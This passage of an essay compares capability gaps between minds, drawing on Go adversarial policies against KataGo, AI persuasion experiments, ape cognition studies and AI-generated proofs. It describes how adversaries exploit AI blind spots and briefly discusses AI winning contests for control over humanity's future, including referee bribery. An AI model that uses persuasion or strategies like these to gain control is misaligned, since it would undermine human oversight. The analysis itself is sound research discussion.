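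Human play in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, seems to fit the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023) examined games from an online platform, using two measures of how far play departs from a single ranking. The first measure sorts strategies into layers by finding those that survive in an equilibrium, setting them aside as the first layer, and repeating the process with the rest. A layer with many strategies is a wide part of the spinning top. The second measure counts cycles of three strategies, because finding the longest cycle is much harder. The results had the spinning-top shape, so cycles occur among real players.

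Combining different games raises a similar difficulty, because two agents with equal overall ratings can have very different abilities, and which of them wins then depends on the game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks AI agents across ten games on a single Elo list, but warns that the list merges abilities as different as planning, spatial reasoning and inferring what other players are thinking. To separate them, 15 AI researchers rated how heavily each game relies on six such abilities.

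### Weak players who beat superhuman programs

The most striking cycle so far comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when it searched deeply enough to beat any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

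The adversary is so weak at Go that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its own win probability typically stays above 99% for most of the game and may not fall until one move before the disaster. An observer who recognises the position knows that this estimate is too high, so KataGo is not epistemically efficient relative to that observer.

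Rating players through a chain of opponents gives an absurd result here. A 97% score against KataGo puts the adversary more than 600 points above it. Amateurs are stronger than the adversary, so they rank higher still, even though KataGo would easily beat them in direct play.

People can use the weakness too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Taken at face value, this result puts the expert more than nine stones above a program that beats every professional, so handicaps can fail as a measure of the gap in the same way as win rates.

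KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a newer version, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences by training a new adversary against each finished program. The first defence was KataGo's continued training on the weakness. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training a defender. The third replaced the program's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

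| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2023, after the first extra training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in 2024, after more of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program from nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The program that went through nine rounds beat all the earlier attackers, and one new adversary's win rate against it fell from 81% at a low search setting to 4% at a higher one. But each defended program often lost to some new opponent, and training the most successful attacker against the nine-round program took only 26% of the computing power used for its defence. People could also carry out several of the new attacks. Tseng and colleagues point out that a novice can easily learn to defend against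 all the variants of the main attack, while the programs had to learn almost every variant separately.

Wang and colleagues could consult KataGo's network about any position as often as they liked, but KataGo could not change its play after a loss. A human champion who kept losing in the same way would soon try something different. The 97% win rate therefore comes from pitting a fixed strategy against an opponent who had unlimited time to study it, and an agent that learns during a match might be much harder to exploit.

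Exploitability measures how far an agent's result against its worst possible opponent falls short of what perfect play would guarantee, so it does not depend on choosing a typical opponent. A player who flips a coin in matching pennies has an exploitability of zero but never gains an edge over anyone. KataGo has a high exploitability and still beats nearly everyone who hasn't studied its weakness. Researchers can't compute exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, so each new adversary only gives a lower bound. An agent's rating is still the better predictor of its result against an ordinary opponent.

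### Contests of persuasion

Outside games, someone has to define a win before a win rate can be measured. Persuasion is a useful case because AI now outperforms experts at it, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader and rated the policy again. The score was the average change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

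The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the policies, prepare for them and earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Another group was made up of professional canvassers who had held thousands of conversations.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
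| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment that included both, while the other leads come from an analysis that combined three experiments. In the debaters' first experiment alone, before the coaching, the AI led them by 6.0 points.

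The size of the gap in these results depends heavily on how a win is defined. If persuaders compete on their estimated average effects, AI wins every time, because none of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's. The measure is therefore saturated. If a win means bringing round someone who started out opposed, AI succeeded with 48% of such people, and the human groups succeeded with 24% to 34%.

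A third definition would give the win to whichever of two conversations changed a mind more. Suppose the standard deviation of these changes across people is 20 points, an invented figure. With a lead of 4.6 points, AI would then beat an elite debater only about 56% of the time. If the winner were whoever had the higher average over 100 conversations each, AI would win about 95% of the time. As in backgammon, the length of the contest largely determines how wide the gap looks.

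None of these is a direct contest like chess. The AI and the debater never argued with each other or for the same person's vote, so neither could answer the other's points or exploit a weakness. This may be why coaching helped so little. A Go expert learned how to beat KataGo by studying an adversary's games. Debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had outscored them, including what it would have written in their place, but they improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

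Speed made a much larger difference. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Much of the gap therefore resembles what Vinge called weak superhumanity, in which a mind is like ours but faster. A model that had practised arguing briefly might have kept some of its lead, however. The unlimited contest is more relevant to concerns about elections, where people would meet the AI without these limits, while the limited contest is better for comparing the quality of arguments.

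The result also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect in those conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points.

A separate experiment on donations gave a clearer result. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The persuaders had a simple goal, and the canvassers had worked for a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. But the effect on a new donation decision had disappeared about four and a half months later.

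A persuader can also be wrong about the policy and still win, whereas a chess player who misjudges the position tends to lose. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims a persuader made strongly predicted how many minds changed, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made false claims.

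## What the measures say about humans and chimpanzees

### Chimpanzees at matching pennies

Chimpanzees can learn to play matching pennies, although they can't play chess or argue about government policy. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), six chimpanzees at Kyoto University played the game on touch screens in three mother-offspring pairs. Each player pressed a button on the left or the right. The matcher earned cubes of apple if both had pressed the same side, and the mismatcher earned them otherwise.

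In two further versions, matching on the left earned the matcher more than matching on the right. Suppose it earns three times as much. If the mismatcher still used both sides equally, the matcher would do best by always pressing left. At equilibrium, the mismatcher presses right 75% of the time. The matcher then wins three cubes a quarter of the time by pressing left, or one cube three quarters of the time by pressing right, so both earn the same on average. If matching on the left earns four times as much, the mismatcher should press right 80% of the time. The matcher should keep using both sides equally, even though only the matcher's rewards have changed.

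The chimpanzees came very close to these odd predictions. Mismatchers pressed right 50%, 73% and 79% of the time in the three versions, where the equilibrium shares are 50%, 75% and 80%. Martin and colleagues also tested 16 Japanese students and 12 men from Bossou, a village in Guinea, on the third version only. People's choices were about 13 percentage points from equilibrium on average, and the chimpanzees' were 2 points from it. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but the difference remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400. Motivation doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the students played for tiny sums and the villagers for substantial ones, and both groups played similarly.

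Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that chimpanzees are at least as good as people at this kind of competition, perhaps because human brains lost some skill at tracking patterns as they specialised in language. An experiment with pigeons makes this less likely. Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, found that pairs of pigeons also reached equilibrium in these games. Pigeons tend to divide their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards each has brought. A simulation of a simple model of this habit also reached equilibrium, so playing near equilibrium doesn't require strategic insight.

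The players in the study always faced their own species, as Caltech explains, so chimpanzees and humans never competed against each other. If a chimpanzee playing exactly at equilibrium had faced a human in the version with equal rewards, it would have won half the rounds on average, whatever the human did.

Pressing each button the right share of the time doesn't make a player hard to predict. A player who always switches sides presses each button half the time, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the pattern. When Martin and colleagues fitted a learning model to the players' choices, it predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than the people's. The chimpanzees also reacted more strongly to their opponents' recent choices, which a good predictor might exploit. This analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which a player had strongly favoured one side.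 Having both species play against the same predictor, such as Shannon's machine, would be a fairer test of which is harder to predict.

### Ayumu and the numerals

The most famous result in favour of a chimpanzee comes from a memory test in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007). Five different numerals appeared scattered over a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and then white squares covered them. The shortest time is about as long as people need to move their eyes once. The player had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the numerals they hid, which random touching would achieve once in 120 attempts.

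The players were nine university students, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and his mother, Ai. The students did worse as the duration got shorter. Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations, and clearly beat the students at the two shorter ones. At 210 milliseconds, he was right about 79% of the time.

Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student had only one. Ayumu had also been learning numerals since he was four. After two people practiced the same task, their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009, *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*).

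Win probability shows how much this matters. Suppose Ayumu and a student see the same display, and a player wins the round by being right when the other is wrong. If Ayumu is right 79% of the time and the student 40%, Ayumu wins 47% of rounds and the student 8%, which is odds of 5.6 to 1, or a gap of about 300 Elo points. The gap between Ayumu and a practised person who is also right 79% of the time would be zero.

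Matsuzawa thought the reply missed the point. WKNO FM (2014) quotes him saying that a chimpanzee can do the task "immediately", and asking why people need to be superior in every domain. Ayumu did well from his first session with the timed displays, but he had already practised a similar task. Practice can't be the whole explanation, though, because his mother, Ai, had worked with numerals for far longer and still scored below the students' average. The results therefore show what one exceptional young chimpanzee can do, but are much weaker evidence about chimpanzees in general.

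People have found it harder to match Ayumu when there are more numerals. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the test online, and about 170 people played it. On five numerals, 66 of them had average scores within 5% of Ayumu's. This probably overstates the players' ability, since half of the players completed no more than 24 trials and the numerals were always consecutive from 1, which made the order easier to work out. When nine numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player was right 18% of the time.

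Ayumu's record with nine numerals comes from an easier test, in which the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. According to Martin and colleagues, he was right over 80% of the time and took 0.67 seconds to make that first touch. Matsuzawa writes in *Primate Memory* that people typically need 10 to 20 seconds to memorise the nine positions, and that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy even after long practice. So Silberberg and Kearns's reply holds for five numerals, but a real difference may remain for nine.

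### Whether apes can predict people

Apes can predict some of what people do. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food some metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards the second bucket, chimpanzees rushed there first. They stayed where they were longer if the person had another reason to get up, such as a call from a walkie-talkie lying in the same direction.

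Someone who is mistaken about the facts is harder to predict. Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) recount in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* that for many years apes showed no reliable sign that they could make such predictions. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tested 19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans with a method developed for infants, which uses eye movements to infer what the viewer expects.

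In the first experiment, the apes watched a film of a man and someone in a King Kong costume.

1. Kong hits the man, then hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man hits that haystack with a stick. The apes see this twice, once for each haystack.
2. Kong hides again and later moves to the other haystack. In one version the man watches this move and then goes indoors, and in the other he goes indoors before it. While he is away, Kong leaves altogether.
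3. The man comes back with his stick and walks towards the middle of the two haystacks. The film ends before he chooses one.

An ape that expects the man to act on his false belief should look at the haystack where he last saw Kong hide. That is Kong's second hiding place if the man saw the move and the first if he missed it. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the second, would therefore be right in only one version. The second experiment used a stone hidden under one of two boxes.

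| Experiment | Apes tested | Looked first at the place the man would expect | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong in a haystack | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Stone under a box | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |

The apes that looked at either place were right 67% of the time in the first experiment and 77% in the second, where chance would give 50%. The first result alone was not statistically significant. When Krupenye and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the same apes, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other. That result was not significant either, but the two rounds combined were. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that a combined analysis of the 29 apes with usable results from both scenarios was statistically reliable.

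Bugnyar also raises the objection that the apes may know nothing about beliefs and may simply have learned that people search for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tested this with 47 apes, most of which had taken part in the original study. Some apes first got to know a screen they could see through from close up, and others an opaque screen that looked identical from a distance. All then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a screen while Kong removed an object. Only an ape that had found the screen opaque should expect the man to be mistaken.

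Apes familiar with the opaque screen spent a larger share of their looking time on the box where the man would expect the object (p = 0.033). But their first looks, the main measure in the original study, went to that box seven times and to the other six times, and the two groups' first looks didn't differ significantly. The looking-time result is some evidence that apes use their own experience to work out what someone else can see, but the study didn't replicate the original first-look result.

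A correct prediction counts when measuring the gap, however the ape arrives at it, but the ape's method affects which other predictions it could make. An ape that relies on the rule that people look for things where they last saw them will be wrong whenever someone has phoned the man to tell him that Kong has left.

These predictions also don't conflict with Vinge's principle, because the apes were predicting a man's mistake, not a choice better than their own. They had information he lacked, because they had watched Kong leave. In forecasting terms, the man was not epistemically efficient relative to the apes, since they knew how his belief was wrong. But anyone who had watched the whole film would have known this too.

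### Bonobos that help an ignorant partner

An ape that knows something a person doesn't can sometimes improve the person's decision. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter acted as the bonobo's partner and sat behind a barrier that either had a window or blocked his view. After the barrier was removed, the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

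Each of the three bonobos had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the food hidden and 24 with one who hadn't. The odds that a bonobo pointed to a cup were about 3.4 times as high when the partner hadn't seen the food hidden (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3), and the bonobos also pointed sooner. They usually pointed to the right cup. The sample is very small, but the researcher Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

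Pointing doesn't always require a prediction. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, give the example of a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the window and point at the key without any idea what the stranger knew or was about to do. The bonobos may likewise have pointed because they had no idea what their partner would do. Royka and Santos suggest testing whether bonobos are surprised when an ignorant person immediately finds food hidden in one of 50 possible places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone can't rule out this explanation.

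Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a simpler explanation. During training, the bonobos learned that a partner who had watched the food being hidden would give it to them without any pointing. When he hadn't watched, staying still earned them food in only a third of trials, so they had a reason to learn to point. Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning during the experiment and found none, but the bonobos could have formed the habit earlier. Tauzin adds that in a larger study, apes with no chance to practise didn't adjust their pointing to what a person knew, while human infants did.

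Whichever explanation is right, the pointing was useful advice. A partner who hadn't seen where the food was hidden would find it a third of the time by guessing, and could do better by following the bonobo. But a young child who had watched the hiding could have given the same advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonobo reasoned better than the person it helped.

### Leaving out a useless step

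In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), chimpanzees dropped part of a plan that a person had shown them. The researchers compared young wild-born chimpanzees at an African sanctuary with children aged three and four. Both groups watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The person first pushed the tool into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then into an opening at the front, where it reached the reward.

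The chimpanzees copied both steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, they could see that the tool in the top hole didn't come near the reward, and they mostly skipped that step. The children copied both steps with either box.

The demonstrator knew that the first step was useless and included it to find out what the chimpanzees would copy. The step served that goal, so including it was not a failure of instrumental efficiency. The chimpanzees improved on the plan for getting the reward, but the demonstrator could have made the same improvement at any time.

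The experiment does show that chimpanzees have one of the abilities an adviser needs, which is to recognize when a step in someone else's plan does nothing, at least when the mechanism is visible. The children may also have recognized this but copied the adult exactly because they thought they were supposed to.

Copying steps that look useless can also be a good policy for someone who understands less than the demonstrator. A learner who skips every step whose effect she can't see will save time on a puzzle box, but if she has never heard of germs, she will also skip washing her hands before surgery, and some of her patients will die of infections.

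A fair test of improvement needs a person who is trying to succeed and makes a real mistake. In the numeral experiment, at 210 milliseconds, the students were doing their best and were usually wrong. A student who could hand her turn to Ayumu would have got more trials right, so unpractised students are not instrumentally efficient relative to him in that domain. He had no side information, since everyone saw the same screen.

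### What the experiments leave out

In all these experiments, the ape had only a few simple things to do, such as pressing a button, looking at a box or pointing to a cup. A task has to be this simple for an ape to take part without language, which rules out the tasks on which people are furthest ahead. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that people couldn't use language in their games, and expect humans to do better than other species when players have to coordinate. The experiments therefore don't measure how wide the gap is across everything that people do.

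Suppose a zoo decides to send a chimpanzee abroad next spring. The staff apply for a permit, book a flight and teach the chimpanzee to walk into a crate by putting fruit inside. The chimpanzee may correctly predict the fruit each time, but it can't predict the flight. It could disrupt the plan by refusing to go in, but it couldn't suggest a better route or notice a mistake in the permit.

Showing a chimpanzee the documents wouldn't help, so the plan meets the condition for strong uncontainability. Someone from the eleventh century could understand a sketch of an air conditioner if given the missing facts, but nobody can do the same for a chimpanzee and a permit, because explaining a permit takes language. Ai is one of the best-trained chimpanzees in the world. Matsuzawa reports that she needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and that she could later describe five red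 pencils by colour, object and number. This is impressive, but understanding travel arrangements for next spring would take far more language than that.

An ape would score zero for both prediction and improvement on plans like this. The measures are saturated, because it would also score zero on a far more complicated plan, such as one to land on the Moon.

### One person, a group or a civilisation

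No single person could carry out the zoo's plan from scratch either, because it depends on aircraft, writing and law, which people developed over many generations. Several commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argue that this accumulated knowledge, rather than individual intelligence, explains most of human dominance. One claims that a child who grew up without human culture would behave no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. The evidence doesn't establish this, since such children have usually also suffered severe neglect.

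Another commenter summarises Joseph Henrich's argument in *The Secret of Our Success* that people are unusual mainly in how well they learn from one another, and that chimpanzees beat them on some measures of raw ability, including working memory and finding equilibria in games. These two examples are weaker than they look, because people's scores improved with practice and pigeons also play well. But the argument about culture doesn't depend on them. Human brains 100,000 years ago were probably much like ours, yet people then had no farming, cities or writing.

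The measured gap therefore depends on whom the ape is compared with. In the table, the results for one person and for practised players come mainly from experiments, and the rest are informal judgments.

| Relation | One person without tools | A group that can talk and practise | A civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest: a fight | An adult chimpanzee would probably win | Hunters with spears would win | People can destroy a forest without the chimpanzees knowing there is a contest |
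| Contest: five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds | Ayumu beats an unpractised student | The best practised players draw level with him | A camera records every numeral |
| Prediction | An ape can often tell where a person will search | It can't foresee a plan that people agreed by talking | Most decisions that affect it happen where it can't observe them |
| Improvement | An ape can point to food that the person didn't see hidden | Someone else may already have seen it and said so | Cameras and records leave an ape little to add |

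The result of the numeral test depends on whom Ayumu is compared with. He does better than one student, as well as a few practised people and far worse than anyone with a phone. If people may use a phone, the test no longer measures memory. Even without one, the students have an advantage, because numerals are also a human invention, which they had used since childhood and Ayumu had to learn.

A fair comparison would also let the ape draw on its own group. Chimpanzees pass on skills. Matsuzawa describes how those at Bossou crack nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, a skill the young take four or five years to learn. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania have the same stones and nuts but no nut-cracking tradition. The Bossou chimpanzees also eat parts of about 200 plant species and know when and where particular fruits are available. A visitor who had to live off that forest would probably eat better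 by following a chimpanzee than by choosing her own food.

This is a more natural case of an ape improving on human choices than any of the experiments, because nobody arranged it and the visitor's mistakes would be real. But the chimpanzee's advantage is local knowledge, and the visitor could acquire much of it by watching, taking notes and asking people in the village. After a season she might not need the chimpanzee, and the next visitor could use her notes to start where she left off.

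## Whether the measures make the superintelligence comparison tractable

The visitor at Bossou can choose food better by following a chimpanzee, even though people would easily win any contest for control of its forest. One of these relations can also hold without another within a single domain.

| Case | Can the opponent predict its moves? | Result of the contest | Can the opponent improve its choices? |
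|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable but weak: someone who picks chess moves by rolling dice, against a novice | No | The novice wins | Yes, on most moves |
| Unbeatable but predictable: the first player in a solved counting game, against someone who knows the solution | Yes, every move | The first player always wins | No |
| Dominant but improvable: a chess engine of 2006, against a grandmaster | Often, but not on close decisions | The engine almost always wins | Sometimes |
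| Optimal yet only drawing: a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe, against a careful child | Mostly | Always a draw | No |

In the counting game, players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player takes one and then always leaves a multiple of four. An opponent who knows this rule can predict every move and will still lose every game. She would win just as reliably if she went first, so we can't infer anything about her ability from her losses.

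A claim about "the gap" therefore has to specify which relation between the two minds it describes. If the worry is that AI could take control of the future from people, the relevant relation is winning contests, and it matters little that people could sometimes improve on the AI's choices. If people plan to check an AI's proposals before acting on them, they need to recognise a bad one. If they are preparing a defence, they need to predict at least what kind of attack will come. An AI might be far ahead in one of these relations but not in another. For example, it might out-persuade everybody with arguments that anyone can understand afterwards.

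### Two scores of zero

Suppose chimpanzees lose all of 1,000 contests against humans, and humans lose all of 1,000 contests against a superintelligence. Anyone with more than a 0.3% chance of winning each contest would have less than a 5% chance of losing them all, so by the Elo formula each gap is probably at least 1,000 points. But the same results could come from one gap of 1,100 points and another of 20,000. Even ten times as many losses would raise the 1,000-point minimum by only about 400 points.

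People might be no better at predicting or improving a superintelligence's plans than apes are at predicting or improving human ones. If the weaker mind scores zero in both comparisons, neither measure can show which gap is larger.

Researchers could try to get more informative results by putting other agents between the two minds, by handicapping the stronger one, or by explaining its strategy to the weaker one and testing whether it understands.

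### Counting the agents in between

Chess ratings already connect beginners to champions through a long chain of players. Vinding uses them to compare the range of human ability with the range above it, putting an early beginner at about 300, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating at 2882 and the best possible chess machine at around 3600. If each step is a rating gap at which the better player scores 75%, the beginner is 13 or 14 steps below Carlsen, and Carlsen is about four steps below the best possible machine. Vinding adds that computers needed more than four decades and a million times more computing power to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

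If ability in general were like this, a superintelligence would be closer to the best humans than the best humans are to beginners. But draws limit how high a chess rating can go, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling in running a company or fighting a war. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game and doesn't represent every relevant task.

To compare the two gaps, both chains must be in the same domain, and a suitable domain is hard to find. People are nearly perfect at most tasks simple enough for a chimpanzee to attempt, such as remembering which cup hides some food, so a superintelligence could hardly do better. Every chimpanzee fails completely at tasks where people could be greatly surpassed, such as designing a vaccine. The best candidates are problems that apes face in nature and people still solve imperfectly, such as living off an unfamiliar forest for a year.

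The chain from chimpanzees to adult humans also needs intermediate agents. Extinct relatives of humans would be ideal, but nobody can test them. Children of different ages could take their place, with each age group beating the one below it and chimpanzees ranking near the bottom. But the order could depend on the task, since chimpanzees might beat six-year-olds at finding fruit and lose to three-year-olds at learning from a demonstration.

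Researchers could use successive AI models, which companies are building anyway, as the chain from humans to superintelligence. This chain ends at the newest model, so extending it to an agent that doesn't exist yet means assuming that later models will keep improving at a known rate in the same domain. Both chains would also need contests of the same length, because a longer contest makes any difference in skill look larger.

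### Finding a fair handicap

Most of life has no equivalent to playing chess without a rook, so a handicap in an open-ended domain would have to be measured in a resource that every agent uses, such as helpers, money or time.

One could ask how many chimpanzees it takes to gather as much fruit as one person, and how many people it takes to run a shop as profitably as one AI. If the answers were 5 and 50, they would at least be in the same unit. This works only for tasks where adding more individuals helps, which rules out tasks like planning a Moon landing, where a thousand chimpanzees would do no better than one.

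A time handicap might distinguish gaps that look identical when both sides get the same time. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. Suppose that people given a century could always match what a superintelligence does in a day. They might still lose every equal-time contest, just as chimpanzees lose to humans, but a handicap of about 36,500 to 1 would make the contest even. Extra time wouldn't close the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because chimpanzees couldn't plan a Moon landing in any amount of time.

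Nobody can run a trial that lasts a century, but researchers could measure how much more time people need than each new AI model to do equally well, and see how fast that ratio grows. They would have to watch for models that learn to play with a handicap without becoming more capable otherwise, as Leela did at knight odds. Letting a real superintelligence compete for control of anything valuable would also be dangerous. A safe imitation might exclude the actions that would decide the real contest, such as bribing the referees.

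### Whether people could follow any explanation

Some people think that enough time would always close the gap. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loosely defines a universal brain as one that can eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent can learn. Human civilisation builds aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees as they are now never will. The post finds no comparable achievement that a superintelligence could manage but humanity could not within the lifetime of the universe. It accepts that a superintelligence might have a much larger memory, follow many lines of thought at once and solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, but it holds that people could eventually solve those problems too.

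Vinding reaches a similar conclusion from history. Humans are the only species with a symbolic language for complex ideas and with technology that each generation improves. The leap from no physics to modern physics can happen only once, and later discoveries can only refine the result. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. He adds that people, by contrast, already have sciences of mind that apply to minds more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam describes a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built from an entire solar system. People can already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

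But we can know the limits on what an agent can do without recognising what it is doing. A chess novice can know every rule of the game and still not see that a grandmaster's quiet pawn move is winning. Physics and economics likewise rule out many things a superintelligence might try, but we can't tell from them which of the remaining plans would work.

People who expect strong uncontainability, in which humans wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if shown it in advance, can still accept that humans could follow each step. For example, a plan for winning a game might need a different answer to everything the opponent could do. If the opponent has two good replies on each of 40 turns, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways the game could go. Each might be easy to follow, but a person checking one every second without sleeping would need about 35,000 years to get through them all.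 If the plan has no shorter justification, nobody could confirm unaided, before the game ended, that it wins.

Limits of memory and attention are easier to overcome. A person who checks each step of an argument with 99.9% reliability has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake, but only about 1 chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000. If a second checker makes independent mistakes with the same reliability, the chance that both miss a given step is one in a million, so together they would get through all 10,000 steps with no undetected mistake 99% of the time. Writing, colleagues and computers can therefore compensate for these limits, though they help less when there is a deadline.

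So both sides could be right. People with unlimited time and paper might eventually understand any plan that a superintelligence could explain, whereas an ape will never understand an export permit. But if people had only a week to decide, they might judge the plan no better than the ape judges the permit.

Even the claim about unlimited time is unproven. Mathematicians have proved that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, but nobody has proved a similar theorem about what humans can learn, and many people never master calculus. *Are Human Brains Universal?* avoids this difficulty by making its claim about civilisation instead of individuals, but a civilisation can contain knowledge that none of its members understands as a whole.

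If the great leap came largely from culture, as Vinding's history suggests, a cleverer brain alone might not produce another. But this would also mean that a huge gap can open without any new kind of brain, so AI systems that accumulated knowledge much faster than people could absorb it might open another one.

### How people caught up with an AI's proof

Mathematics in 2026 tests how well people can absorb what AI discovers. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night in October, solving 372 major open problems. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

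Later that month, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each of n variables must be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in the new algorithm is about

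2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Once n is large enough, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false.

Fortnow wrote in the same week as OpenAI's announcement and already linked to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Both aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version for understanding the proof. Bernardo Subercaseaux also noticed that the result gives a faster way to simulate certain theoretical machines. Simplifying an argument and drawing new consequences from it are better evidence of understanding than checking it line by line.

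The explanation spread beyond specialists within four weeks. In *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Siggy (2026), a blogger whose doctorate is in physics rather than computer science, set out to give a rough outline of the argument.

Fortnow doesn't say how much AI helped O'Donnell and Kintali write their versions. A week earlier, in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he had recommended asking AI for help with difficult steps, and hoped that people or "human-AI collaborations" would simplify the most important of the October results. If AI did much of the simplifying, the follow-up proofs are weaker evidence that people could have caught up by themselves, though they would still show that a simpler explanation existed. A test of what people can understand once shown doesn't depend on who writes the explanation, as long as readers can then use the idea without help.

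People can also check a proof without understanding it. Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had no answer. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs, even after hearing their authors explain them.

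Humans wrote all of those proofs, so failing to understand an AI's proof is weak evidence of a gap between minds. A fair test would compare how long specialists need for AI proofs and for human proofs of similar length and difficulty. It would also have to allow for poor writing, since many readers complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written. Fortnow found that Claude, Anthropic's model, explains proofs better, although it may be worse at finding them.

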